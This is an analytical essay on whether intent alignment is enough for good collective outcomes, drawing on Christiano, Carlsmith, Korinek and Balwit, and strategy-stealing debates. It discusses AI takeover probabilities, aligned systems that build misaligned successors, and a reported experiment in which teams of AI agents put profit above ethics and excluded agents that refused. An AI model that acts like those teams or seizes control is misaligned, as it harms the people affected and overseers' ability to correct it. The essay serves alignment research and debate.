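# Did anyone claim that intent alignment is enough for good collective outcomes?

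## What it would mean for intent alignment to be enough

An AI system is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. This version of the idea comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defined alignment by a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Critics often argue that a world full of such systems could still end badly, because the systems would work for people who want different things. Defenders often answer that nobody ever claimed intent alignment was enough. Whether anybody did depends on what "enough" means, and it can mean at least four things.

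Suppose two haulage firms compete for the same contracts, and each uses an AI negotiator to set its prices. Each negotiator tries to get what its owner wants and hides nothing from the owner. If both firms hold their prices, each earns 10 a month. If one cuts while the other holds, the cutter earns 14 and the other earns 2. If both cut, each earns 5. Cutting earns a firm more whatever its rival does, so each negotiator recommends it and each owner agrees. Both firms end up with 5 when they could have had 10. Neither negotiator disobeyed or misunderstood its owner, and smarter negotiators would have reached the same result sooner.

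Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The customers benefit, so some people still want this result. Nobody would want it if the owners funded the last round of cuts by spending less on brake maintenance. Customers would lose cargo, drivers would get hurt, and each owner would gladly pay for proper brakes if the other did too. An arms race between two states works in much the same way. Each buys weapons because the other might, and both end up poorer and no safer.

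Two very capable, loyal negotiators might draft a joint maintenance standard for their owners to sign, but their loyalty doesn't guarantee this. The owners would still be tempted to cheat after signing, so the agreement would need inspections, penalties or some other means of enforcement. Some agreements would also be unwelcome, because rivals who can agree on brakes to protect the public can also form a cartel to keep prices up.

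Loyal agents can fail to coordinate even when their owners' interests don't conflict. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that strategic interaction often has several stable outcomes, and that separate choices won't necessarily lead to one that is sensible for the group. If both hauliers would prefer a shared booking system, but each will switch only after the other has, their negotiators may wait just as long as the owners would.

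### One operator or many

The terms for such cases come from Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and each term gives the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second. One haulier with one negotiator is single/single delegation, and one haulier with a fleet of AI dispatchers is single/multi. If the two hauliers merge and share a negotiator but still disagree about strategy, the delegation is multi/single. In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions delegate to many AI systems that affect one another.

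Single-single alignment, which some authors call "one-to-one" or "atomic" alignment, is the alignment of one AI system with one person or institution. It can hold for every pair in a multi-multi world, as it did for the hauliers. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough for an AI system to model it as one human. A firm whose directors are suing each other probably isn't, but Critch and Krueger left open which institutions are.

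*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) approaches the same gap through welfare economics. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals and take into account everyone it affects. The two differ in whether they account for externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and aren't compensated.

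Their best illustration is a man named Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system also increases political polarisation. In one version of the story, Mark is dismayed. He gave the system too narrow a goal and got something he didn't want, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another version, he learns about the polarisation and carries on, so the system is doing what its operator wants and the failure is social. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, but better direct alignment would help only in the first.

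Korinek and Balwit tentatively classify Christiano's definition as one of direct alignment, since his operator might want something that harms other people. But they count botched execution as a failure of direct alignment, while an intent-aligned system can try its best and still botch the job. They also complain that writers on alignment say "we" and "our" without saying who that is. Christiano is similarly loose in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he described an AI that does its best for "you" and, a few sentences later, one that does its best for "us". The dispute about many operators is about the difference between the two, though his choice of pronouns in conversation is weak evidence of his view.

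Korinek and Balwit note that direct alignment would also produce social alignment if the people who set a system's goals were perfect altruists. But they add that an altruist who misreads what society wants becomes a dictator.

An AI system can harm others without being socially misaligned. When one corporation's system wins market share from another, the loser bears a large cost, but society permits such competition as long as it benefits consumers and stays within the law. By that test, society would accept the hauliers' price war but not their neglected brakes. The test is harder to pass between countries, where a military system can serve the whole of one nation faithfully and still leave the world worse off.

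### From a division of labour to a guarantee

People can work on intent alignment without believing that it is enough in any sense. In a 2019 talk, *AI Alignment Landscape*, Christiano placed intent alignment within the larger problem of "making AI go well", which his overview slide divides into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. With this *decomposition*, people can work on each part separately without claiming that it is the whole problem.

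Beyond the decomposition there are four claims that somebody might make, here from strongest to weakest.

1. The *guarantee claim*: if every AI system is intent-aligned, the collective outcome is certain to be good.
2. The *default claim*: if AI systems are intent-aligned, people and institutions will probably reach a good collective outcome with their help.
3. The *risk-share claim*: solving intent alignment would remove most of the existential risk from AI, that is, the risk of human extinction or of harm with comparable moral weight.
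4. The *priority claim*: one more researcher does more good working on intent alignment than on coordination.

The order is rough. The guarantee claim entails the default claim, but the default claim doesn't entail the risk-share claim. Suppose a world with aligned AI has an 80% chance of ending well, and a world that never solved alignment would have had a 75% chance. The default claim is then true, but solving alignment has removed only 5 of the 25 percentage points of risk, so the risk-share claim is false. The priority claim depends on how much progress one extra person can make, and none of the other claims do. Even the guarantee claim doesn't entail it, since a problem can be all that matters and still be hopeless, or already have more people working on it than it can use.

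One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. If the neglected brakes count as a bad outcome, the two hauliers are such a counterexample, but they don't refute the default claim, because one bad case is compatible with good outcomes most of the time. Much criticism of alignment likewise challenges only the guarantee. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that "alignment does not compose", meaning that aligned parts can make up a harmful whole and that each level of organisation needs its own assurance. This argument includes no estimate of how often the whole goes wrong, so it counts only against certainty.

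*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that seems to support him most directly. The researchers wrote 12 tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics. Ten were consultancy briefs modelled on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, and two were software jobs. They compared a single AI agent with a team of agents built from the same model and given different roles. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Single agents also refused more tasks outright, which earned them perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded refusals.

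The transcripts suggest that this happens because agents handling a narrow part of the job overlook the ethical limits on the whole job, and because the others stop emailing any agent that refuses to take part and carry on without it.

This result should trouble anyone who expected the agents to keep one another honest. It is less relevant to rival operators, because every agent in a team served the same goal, which makes the set-up closer to single/multi delegation than to the case of the rival hauliers. The ethics score measured conduct against the developer's published principles, and the teams did better on the goals the client had set. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this looks more like a failure of social alignment than of direct alignment. Großmann cites this experiment and several others on groups of agents, but concedes that none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly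 aligned beforehand. The results are evidence against the hope that present-day safety training carries over from a model to a team. The hauliers' arithmetic is better evidence against the guarantee claim, which assumes perfect intent alignment from the start.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised a related worry that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into outcomes nobody wanted. It also says that researchers know very little about how agents behave in complex settings with many other agents. These concerns are a reason to study the problem, but they are not yet backed by much measurement.

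### Good by what standard

All four claims use a word like "good" or "risk", and none has a definite meaning until someone says what counts as good or as a risk. The least demanding standard is that humanity does not go extinct. A more demanding one is that people keep control over their future. The most demanding is that the future comes close to the best one possible.

The example of the hauliers with bad brakes refutes the guarantee claim only on the most demanding standard for a good outcome, because people die on the roads but humanity survives and stays in charge. A defender who means only that intent alignment guarantees we avoid extinction can accept the whole example and still hold the claim. To refute that version, a critic needs to show how competition between loyal systems could kill everyone, and an arms race is a more promising place to look than a price war.

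Critch and Krueger chose extinction as their standard partly because it is fairly concrete and people with very different values can agree to avoid it. A standard of "beneficial" AI would first require an account of what benefits humanity, and human preferences are ill-defined, changeable and in conflict. Korinek and Balwit make a similar point using social choice theory. No general method turns the preferences of many individuals into one complete and consistent ranking, so a society ranks some options clearly and leaves others unranked, and larger groups leave more options unranked. Avoiding extinction is one of the few goals they expect nearly all of humanity to agree on. There may be no agreed answer to whether a future is close to the best possible.

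The default claim is therefore easiest to believe on the extinction standard. Owners don't want to die, and a loyal system that predicted disaster would try to warn them. The claim is harder to believe on the control standard, because people may willingly hand over decisions, a little at a time, for convenience. On the near-best standard, the claim depends on what operators want, because loyalty to them only helps if they want the right things.

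Großmann considers the objection that alignment is only meant to prevent catastrophe, not to cure every bad effect of AI. He answers that this assumes we can identify catastrophic risks in advance, whereas in a complex society small changes can build on each other and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely such an outcome is, and the default, risk-share and priority claims are all about probabilities or amounts.

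### An invented example with numbers

As a made-up example using the extinction standard, suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 20%. Of that, 14 percentage points come from misaligned systems and 6 from conflict or competition among aligned ones.

Solving alignment removes 14 of the 20 points of risk, or 70%, so the risk-share claim holds. The guarantee claim fails because 6 points remain. The default claim holds because a world with 6 points of risk will probably be fine.

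A researcher choosing between the two fields might be able to cut the 14 points from alignment by 1%, which is 0.14 points, or the 6 points from coordination by 5%, which is 0.30 points. The priority claim would then fail, even though alignment is the larger problem. Such a difference is possible if few people have worked on coordination and the easier ideas haven't been tried. But if the researcher could cut the coordination risk by less than about 2.3%, the priority claim would hold. So two people can agree on the size of both risks and still disagree about which field the researcher should choose.

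Simple subtraction slightly overstates how much solving alignment would help, because it assumes that every world saved from misalignment stays safe afterward. Out of 100 possible worlds, 86 get past the danger of misalignment, and 6 of those (about 7%) go wrong through conflict. If the other 14 were saved from misalignment and then faced the same 7% risk, about one of them would still be lost. Solving alignment would therefore remove about 65% of the total risk instead of 70%. The correction is small here, but it grows with the danger from conflict.

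Changing what counts as a catastrophe has a larger effect, even with the same AI systems. If permanent loss of human control also counts, misaligned systems might account for 18 points of risk and competition among aligned ones for 22. By simple subtraction, solving alignment would then remove 18 of the 40 points, or 45%, and the risk-share claim would be false.

### Evidence that somebody held a claim

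The best evidence that someone held one of these claims is an explicit statement. The next best is an argument that depends on the claim. For example, someone who proposes to solve alignment first and let aligned systems help sort out the rest is relying on something like the default claim, whether or not they state it. Research practice is the weakest evidence, because people choose projects for many reasons, including skill, funding and colleagues.

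Christiano's 2019 slide shows why what people work on is weak evidence that they think intent alignment is enough. He highlighted the parts of alignment where he spends most of his time, but he also included a box for coping with AI's impacts, so his focus on alignment doesn't show that he thought the rest was unimportant.

Explicit statements also need careful reading. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem, and he takes this to mean that development could safely resume afterwards. The quoted sentence does make a solution necessary, but he infers from the word "until" that a solution would also be sufficient. That inference is perhaps natural, but it is weaker evidence than a plain assertion. "The alignment problem" may well also cover more here than getting a system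 to try to do what its operator wants.

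## How Christiano and others defined the problem, and what they left out

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano defines alignment for one AI system, A, and one operator, H. He compares an aligned A to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants, and he would consider the alignment problem solved if we built such an AI. He doesn't discuss what happens when two such AIs work for people who want different things.

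An assistant can be aligned in Christiano's sense and still be wrong about what a person wants. In his example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how we read the phrase. On the *de re* reading, it means that A is trying to get the particular thing H wants, which is false because H wants oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, it means that A is trying to do whatever H wants, which is true because A buys apples in the belief that H wants them. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading.

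Christiano allows that an aligned system may misunderstand an instruction or misjudge when to interrupt H with a question. It may overlook a side effect because it knows too little about the world, or notice the side effect without realising that H would mind. It may also make moral and psychological errors, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

That last error is much more serious than buying the wrong fruit. Suppose a laboratory asks an aligned system to design its successor. The system does its best, but the successor's motives have a flaw that nobody notices. Every AI system in the world was aligned until the successor started running. So the guarantee claim fails on Christiano's own definition, even with a single operator and no rivals, because good intentions don't rule out a disastrous mistake. The claim is worth arguing about only if a defender adds that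 the systems are also very competent.

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine-learning system to "try", and he warned against equating its motives with what its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to define, and he considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

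### Much less urgent than what?

Christiano preferred the narrow definition because a broader one would include many subproblems that he thought were "much less urgent" and would probably need totally different techniques.

He wrote this while discussing whether correcting an AI's moral and psychological errors should count as alignment, so it is a narrower claim than a ranking of alignment above everything else. In a postscript he also separates alignment from "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". Neither list includes coordination between operators, so the wording doesn't commit him to any of the four claims about collective outcomes.

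In the comments under the post, Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, still objected to the wording. He said it excluded problems he considered crucial from "alignment" and implied that they mattered less. The problems he meant were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano replied that a definition shouldn't be used to rank research by stealth, and that he shouldn't have written the sentence. It wasn't obvious to him that alignment had higher priority than these problems or other aspects of safety. Later in the thread he decided that the sentence did more or less reflect his view, explaining that the narrow definition picks out one high-priority problem but not all of them.

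He also separated urgency from the priority claim. Someone can think that X is more urgent than Y and should have ten times as many people working on it, but still believe that the next person would do more good on Y.

Christiano did defend something like the priority claim, but against a different alternative, work on how society's values change. He guessed that such work was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. He thought there was a better than one-in-three chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 years of subjective time, and that misalignment would then destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value, an expected loss of about 0.3% a year. Dai thought the two risks were comparable, and pointed out that about 20 people worked full-time on AI motivation while nobody he knew of worked on well-meaning AI corrupting human values. Christiano then accepted a ratio of roughly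 ten researchers to one. By that ratio, the neglected problem should have had two researchers, so the next researcher should have worked on it. This is hard to reconcile with his guess about cost-effectiveness.

Dai also asked for a list of the problems that the definition left out. Christiano's "very partial" answer included other destructive technologies, social control, and small groups with enough resources to destroy the world. It also included stronger incentives for conflict between actors with different long-term values. So he considered rivalry between operators from the beginning and placed it outside alignment, which is good evidence that he meant to divide the larger problem into parts.

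Christiano was more optimistic in one remark in the thread. He worried that economic or military competition could force people's values to change for the worse, but he expected aligned AI to address this eventually by separating what people value from the skills they need to compete. An owner could keep her values and let the AI compete for her. This is a small part of the default claim, and it wouldn't help the two hauliers, who ruined each other's profits even though their values never changed.

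### Motivation first, competence later

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on the post, and several readers found his comment clearer than the definition itself. He contrasted two ways of dividing the task of building AI that does what we want. One is to define the desired behaviour and then work out how to obtain it. The other is to build a system that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

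For a haulier, the first approach would mean writing down exactly what a perfect dispatcher would do about profit, safety and drivers' hours, then optimising for that. If the haulier leaves out brake wear, a powerful optimiser will wear out the brakes. Under the second approach, the dispatcher tries to help, notices that the brakes might matter, and asks about them.

Shah preferred the second approach partly because people can already be motivated to help. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals. He also expected errors to do less damage under it, since incompetence probably leads to small problems, while a slightly wrong definition can produce a terrible result. Its drawbacks, he wrote, were that it is informal and that researchers had done little work on it.

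Shah's comment comes closer to the risk-share claim than Christiano's post does. Shah wrote that the split isolates "the major, urgent difficulty in a single subproblem". He argued that a system trying to do what we want could make mistakes but was much less likely to cause human extinction, apart from cases like the unaligned successor. He later told Dai he thought that solving motivation and leaving competence for later would solve most of the problem.

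"The problem" in that sentence is how to build an AI system that does what "we" want. Shah's split covers the ways a system could fail the people it serves. It leaves out war between two groups whose systems serve them well. So someone can agree that motivation is most of the difficulty in building a helpful system and still doubt that it is most of the existential risk from AI.

The dispute over whether anyone claimed sufficiency also appears in this thread, with only one operator involved. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that intent alignment was ill-defined and too weak a condition to deal with the urgent core of the problem. She argued that an AI with good intentions and a badly mistaken picture of the world might carry out a sophisticated plan that was catastrophic for its user. Shah agreed that intent alignment doesn't cover every failure, but said, correctly,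 that the post had been explicit about that in many places. He also told Kosoy that intent alignment covered a large proportion of the possible failures and looked particularly amenable to a solution. Her objection does bear on that proportion, which is smaller than he thought if well-meant catastrophes are common.

### Christiano's later estimates

In his 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano kept the definition and used the more specific name "intent alignment". He estimated that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, allowing for the chance that people succeed. If people definitely failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%.

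He called the 10–20% a minority of the total amount by which humanity would fall short of its potential, so he thought solving alignment would leave most of the expected shortfall in place. This doesn't refute the risk-share claim, because the total includes losses unrelated to AI.

Filan asked whether misalignment was the main existential risk from AI. Christiano described two other kinds. One comes from AI speeding up events in general. If AI compresses centuries of change into a few years, a nuclear war that might have been centuries away could happen in a couple of years, and people would see it as caused by AI. He compared this to blaming nuclear war on the industrial revolution, which he thought was reasonable. This affects the claim about misalignment's share of the risk, because the more of these disasters we attribute to AI, the smaller that share becomes.

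Christiano thought such disasters were mostly a problem for the later civilisation, which AI systems would largely run. This is weaker than the default claim, since he could believe those systems would be better placed to deal with a future war without believing they would probably prevent it.

The other kind arises in the early transition, before AI is competent enough to help much. Here he was most scared that people would deliberate badly about what they want. A society whose values have gone wrong will be happy with the result, so nobody will be left to object.

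In 2023 Christiano published a list of probabilities for different kinds of "doom". *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post, reproduces the list. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from still smarter AI that those systems build. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

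| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Total | With AI takeover | Without takeover | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die | 20% | 11% | 9% | 55% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 46% | 22% | 24% | 48% |

Deaths without takeover, from causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism, account for 9 of the 24 points in the lower row. The other 15 cover futures that go permanently wrong in some other way, which one reader summed up as humanity "going crazy" after getting AI.

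Anyone who believes these numbers is unlikely to believe the guarantee claim. Both could be true only if misaligned AI caused all 24 percentage points of the risk of irreversible damage without takeover, which is hard to believe because that category includes war and terrorism. Christiano's figures would support the risk-share claim on one standard but not the other, since takeover accounts for slightly more than half of the risk that most people die and slightly less than half of the risk of irreversible damage.

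As in the earlier invented example, simple subtraction overstates how much solving alignment would reduce the risk, and here the difference is large. Of the 78 worlds in 100 without a takeover, 24 go wrong anyway, or about 31%. If solving alignment prevented takeovers in the other 22 and they faced the same risk, about 7 of them would still go wrong. The total risk would fall from 46% to 31%, a reduction of only about a third.

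Even that calculation assumes that alignment has no effect on the other dangers. Alignment might reduce them, if trustworthy advisers help governments avoid wars, or increase them, if an aggressive government gets an army that never disobeys. Takeover is also an imperfect proxy for misalignment, because a system might take over on someone's instructions. And some of the 7 points from AI-built AI could come from the honest mistake described in the 2018 post, where an aligned system builds an unaligned one.

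Christiano's figures also account for the efforts he expected people to make. He put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at 15% in the list, but at around 50% if people made no effort to avoid it. Alignment work may therefore remove a good deal of risk that the 22% doesn't include. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The difference between 48% and 55% isn't meaningful at that precision.

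The figures give more support to the default claim. If there is no takeover, they imply about a 69% chance that humanity avoids irreversible damage for ten years. But avoiding irreversible damage isn't the same as reaching a good outcome. A comment on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives the example of an AI-stabilised dictatorship under one immortal ruler. Things are clearly not going well there, but whether the damage is permanent depends on the ruler's psychology. So 69% is an upper limit on the chance of a good outcome, and the chance could be below half by a demanding standard.

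### What a solution would leave unsolved

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defined the boundary of the problem more explicitly than anyone had in 2018. In Carlsmith's account, people solve it if they build superintelligent AI agents, become able to safely draw on those agents' main beneficial capabilities, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and avoid a "loss of control". He uses that term for a scenario in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet.

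Carlsmith's definition differs slightly from intent alignment because it leaves the AI's motives open. A system that would rather do something else counts as long as people can get its help safely. But the definition has the same gap about rival operators. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade another country hasn't gone rogue, and neither has an AI that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world. "Access" to benefits is also compatible with a totalitarian regime that uses superintelligence mainly for bad ends. If people voluntarily hand over so much power that AI systems run civilisation, that doesn't count as a loss of control either, though Carlsmith says it could still be bad.

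He also set aside stricter standards. A solution in his sense doesn't have to work for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or keep up with extremely reckless competitors. It doesn't have to last forever, or even for a few decades. The AI doesn't have to share all the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

Carlsmith says that a solution is "very much not enough" to avoid losing control later, even in the near term. One developer might solve the problem when it is already too late, because a rogue AI has escaped elsewhere or because the developer has too little power compared with careless rivals. So even a complete success for one developer might not prevent the disaster that alignment research is meant to prevent. For the risk-share claim to hold, everyone who could cause a catastrophe must have the solution and use it.

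Carlsmith still thought the problem worth solving on its own, largely because people would then have safe, superintelligent help with everything else, including governance and coordination. That is a reason to expect better odds of a good outcome, but it is weaker than the default claim, because he doesn't say that people would probably take the advice or that rival groups would agree on what to ask for.

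### A narrow definition with a broad name

Readers can misunderstand a term even when it is carefully defined, a problem Dai also raised with Christiano. Arbital, a reference site that MIRI researchers used, had defined "AI alignment" as the whole study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". Defined that way, a complete solution to alignment is almost trivially enough for a good outcome. Somebody who learned the term from Arbital and then heard that Christiano was optimistic about alignment would think he was optimistic about far more than he was.

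Christiano answered that most people already used "alignment" to mean pointing an AI in the intended direction, and that nearly every topic Arbital listed under alignment fitted this narrower sense. The broad definition also included many problems that would exist without AI. He preferred the older term "beneficial AI" for the wider goal. But he acknowledged in the post that he had once used "the alignment problem" more broadly, to include efforts to clarify human values.

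In the same exchange, Christiano quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who favoured a term that would let researchers discuss system design without getting drawn into debates about "bad actors and inter-group dynamics". That is a sensible way to keep a technical meeting on track, but it means that people who say "alignment" have set those dynamics aside, and their listeners may not realise it.

The word "solve" adds to the confusion. Carlsmith's definition allows you to solve the problem and then fail on it later, which he concedes sounds strange. He also observes that people sometimes take the alignment problem to mean building AI that we could happily let run the world entirely in our place. Anyone who understands it that way will take "we can solve alignment" as a promise about the whole future.

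The objection therefore does explain how careful authors get misread. "Intent alignment" is a better name for that reason, and critics who see only the word "alignment" in a research plan can fairly ask what its author means by it. But a misleading name is poor evidence of what an author believed, especially one who wrote at the start of his post that his definition was significantly narrower than some others.

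## The strategy-stealing assumption and the ways it can fail

Christiano's 2018 definition left open what else must be true for people with aligned AI systems to keep control of their future. He took up part of that question in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which takes its name from a proof about board games.

In the game of Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and a draw is impossible. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that same strategy as if he were moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so he would win too, and they can't both win. The second player therefore has no such strategy, so the first player must have one. John Nash found this strategy-stealing argument in the 1940s. It works because any plan open to one player is open to the other, though it doesn't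 reveal the winning moves.

### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

If humans control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AI controls the other 1%, Christiano hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources will, in expectation, go to things humans like. The argument comes from alignment researcher Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a total fixed at 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players and their actions just swaps their shares.

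1. Divide the world into 100 players with 1% of the resources each. One is the misaligned AI and the other 99 are groups of humans.
2. The AI has some policy for choosing its actions, which may involve chance.
3. Each human group independently follows the same policy.
4. All 100 players are now in the same position, so each has the same expected share.
5. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100 and the humans together expect 99/100.

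The figures are right, and the 99 groups don't have to cooperate with one another to get this result. But a smaller majority can be guaranteed less than its proportional share. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players can secure that fraction of the total, where k is a whole number above 1. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% can secure 99% of the total. The largest k that works for a coalition of 60% is 2, so the theorem guarantees it only half.

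A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that a majority can even lose. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar into a pot that the smaller group shares. Two of the five are allies and choose different colours. The other three are a majority, but they lose three dollars in total if they all choose the same colour, and 50 cents in total if they split two to one. So people are much safer with 99% of the resources than with 60%.

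Taylor also saw a difficulty in applying the theorem to the real world. The majority has to know the minority's policy, and she didn't think it was obvious how the majority could adapt that policy to its own position, since the best way to gather resources depends on where you are and what you already have.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it. This matters because people, unlike an AI that wants paperclips, don't yet know what they want in the long run.

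Christiano finds the assumption most plausible for gathering resources, since an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and put the money in a different bank account. If a minority prefers to work with people who share its values, the majority can do the same and has more such people to work with. He admits he has no clean argument for the assumption and treats it as a plausible default.

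### What could break the symmetry

He then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first is a failure to align AI. If every very smart AI ends up wanting paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Alignment is therefore one condition of the assumption, and the other ten items are ways it might still fail even if AI is aligned.

| What could go wrong | How serious Christiano thought it was |
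|---|---|
| People can't align AI | The most important of the eleven |
| Values change between generations | Perhaps a tenth as worrying as other changes in values |
| Institutions pursue their own goals | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| Rivals threaten human lives | The most extreme defence would work, and people almost certainly won't need it |
| Rivals manipulate the people an AI serves | Possibly worse than threats to their lives |
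| Some values are easier to argue for | More important than either kind of human fragility |
| A minority makes threats when bargaining | No strong view, but it could be a big deal |
| Reckless groups take risks that others avoid | Not a big deal, though he could easily be wrong |
| Groups with simple values coordinate better | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulated civilisations affect the outcome | No obvious effect on the argument |
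| People want things other than long-run influence | Mostly not a big deal, but he wasn't confident |

Lukas Finnveden observed in a comment under the post that several of these have a common cause. AI systems and institutions are easier to build around goals that are easy to check, and simple goals are easier to coordinate around. A haulage firm, for example, can measure the cost of a delivery far more easily than the delivery's contribution to a decent society. If large organisations work best when they pursue measures like this, society may end up optimising something like those measures, even though nobody would have chosen them.

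Christiano thought institutions were too weak to be the main danger. He argued that a company of 10,000 people may be smarter than any one person, but most of its influence goes to people as wages and dividends, and it behaves antisocially because influential humans want the money. This is a good argument about companies that need employees, but if AI does all the work, the wages disappear and only the shareholders tie the company to anyone's values. He did write that institutions would concern him more if AI alignment weren't an issue.

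Persuasion can also favour simple goals. It might be easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to pursue something subtler, and people with subtler values couldn't copy that advantage. Christiano didn't want to rule out honest argument as a way for values to change. But if someone used a brute-force search to find an argument that could persuade a person to maximise complexity, he wouldn't assume the result was fine.

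Other failures arise because people have to stay alive and sane to work out what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague. Christiano suggests that, in the extreme case, people could go into storage until the danger had passed. Manipulation is harder to escape. If an AI serves "whatever Paul wants", a rival can redirect it by changing what Paul wants, and Paul may not be willing to stop talking to other people to prevent this.

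People also spend resources on their lives today, so an AI that invests everything can increase its share of influence. If humans devoted only a tenth of their resources to the long run, Christiano thought the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He saw this as a one-time loss, which a majority might recover by taxing savers. Dai called this "too glib", because on reflection people might wish they had cared far more about the long run, and even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's value.

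In reply, Christiano added another way the assumption could fail, which he said probably belonged in the post. Even after researchers understand alignment, plenty of people may not bother with it and may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. The share of the world that humans control at the start can therefore shrink without any rival taking it.

### Threats and people who want destruction

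Taylor's proof assumes a fixed total payoff, which rules out gaining an advantage by threatening to reduce it, but such threats can work when the total isn't fixed. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. An even split would multiply the minority's share by fifty. The majority can't gain by copying the tactic, because an even split would reduce its share. Of the failures Christiano lists, this is the one on which he had the least settled opinion, and the closest to an ordinary conflict between human groups whose AIs serve them well.

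Christiano was less worried about reckless groups, because he thought it was much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Dai replied that this left out people who want everyone dead, for example to end suffering, and who could build AI to help them. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. An AI that faithfully helped one of them would be intent-aligned, so if it succeeded, the guarantee claim would be false even on the extinction standard.

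### Can a deferential AI keep up?

Dai's longest exchange with Christiano was about whether an aligned AI could match an unaligned one. Christiano wanted AI to be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it keeps its user informed and in control and lets the user correct it. Dai thought a corrigible AI would lose to an unaligned one. He wrote that a person playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that the opponent is taking better positions and still be unable to do anything about it, short of handing every move to an AI that plays to win.

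Christiano answered that he meant an AI that looks for the best way to fulfill a user's wish, something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than one that waits for instructions such as "start a car company". The AI wouldn't need to observe the rival's strategy, because it could find a strategy by whatever procedure the rival used.

Dai suspected Christiano of using a narrow idea of the user's preferences to argue that the AI is safe and a broad one to argue that it is competitive. Christiano clarified that he meant what the user would prefer on reflection. He conceded that he had used some terms inconsistently but doubted that the inconsistency hid an important problem.

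Christiano's answer explains how an aligned AI could keep up, but it requires a lot from alignment. The user can't check a superhuman plan for gaining influence, so he has to trust that the AI has understood what he would want. The AI must also plan as well as any rival, and Christiano told Dai that alignment was "supposed to give you" a procedure that works just as well as the unaligned one. His 2018 definition didn't require this, since it counted even the assistant who bought the wrong fruit as aligned.

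### The advantage of identical values

Christiano credited Dai with the worry that groups with simple, shared values might coordinate better. Unaligned AI systems with explicit goals and 1% of resources could agree on a compromise between those goals and pursue it efficiently, while humans with the other 99% might fail to form 99 equally effective coalitions.

Dai had described one way this could happen in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Two AI systems might merge by combining their utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes, after which they would have nothing to fight about. But an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging matters in competition, the feature that keeps the first AI safe also puts it at a disadvantage. This argument depends on AI systems having goals they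 can isolate and combine, which they may not have.

Dai's argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) doesn't depend on such goals. Large companies waste effort because their members want different things. Managers have to monitor employees, departments hide information from each other, and people act in their own interest even when it hurts the firm. This waste grows faster than the number of employees, which is one reason companies stop growing. If all the workers were copies of one AI that was intent-aligned to the chief executive, nearly all of this waste would disappear, and the company could become far larger.

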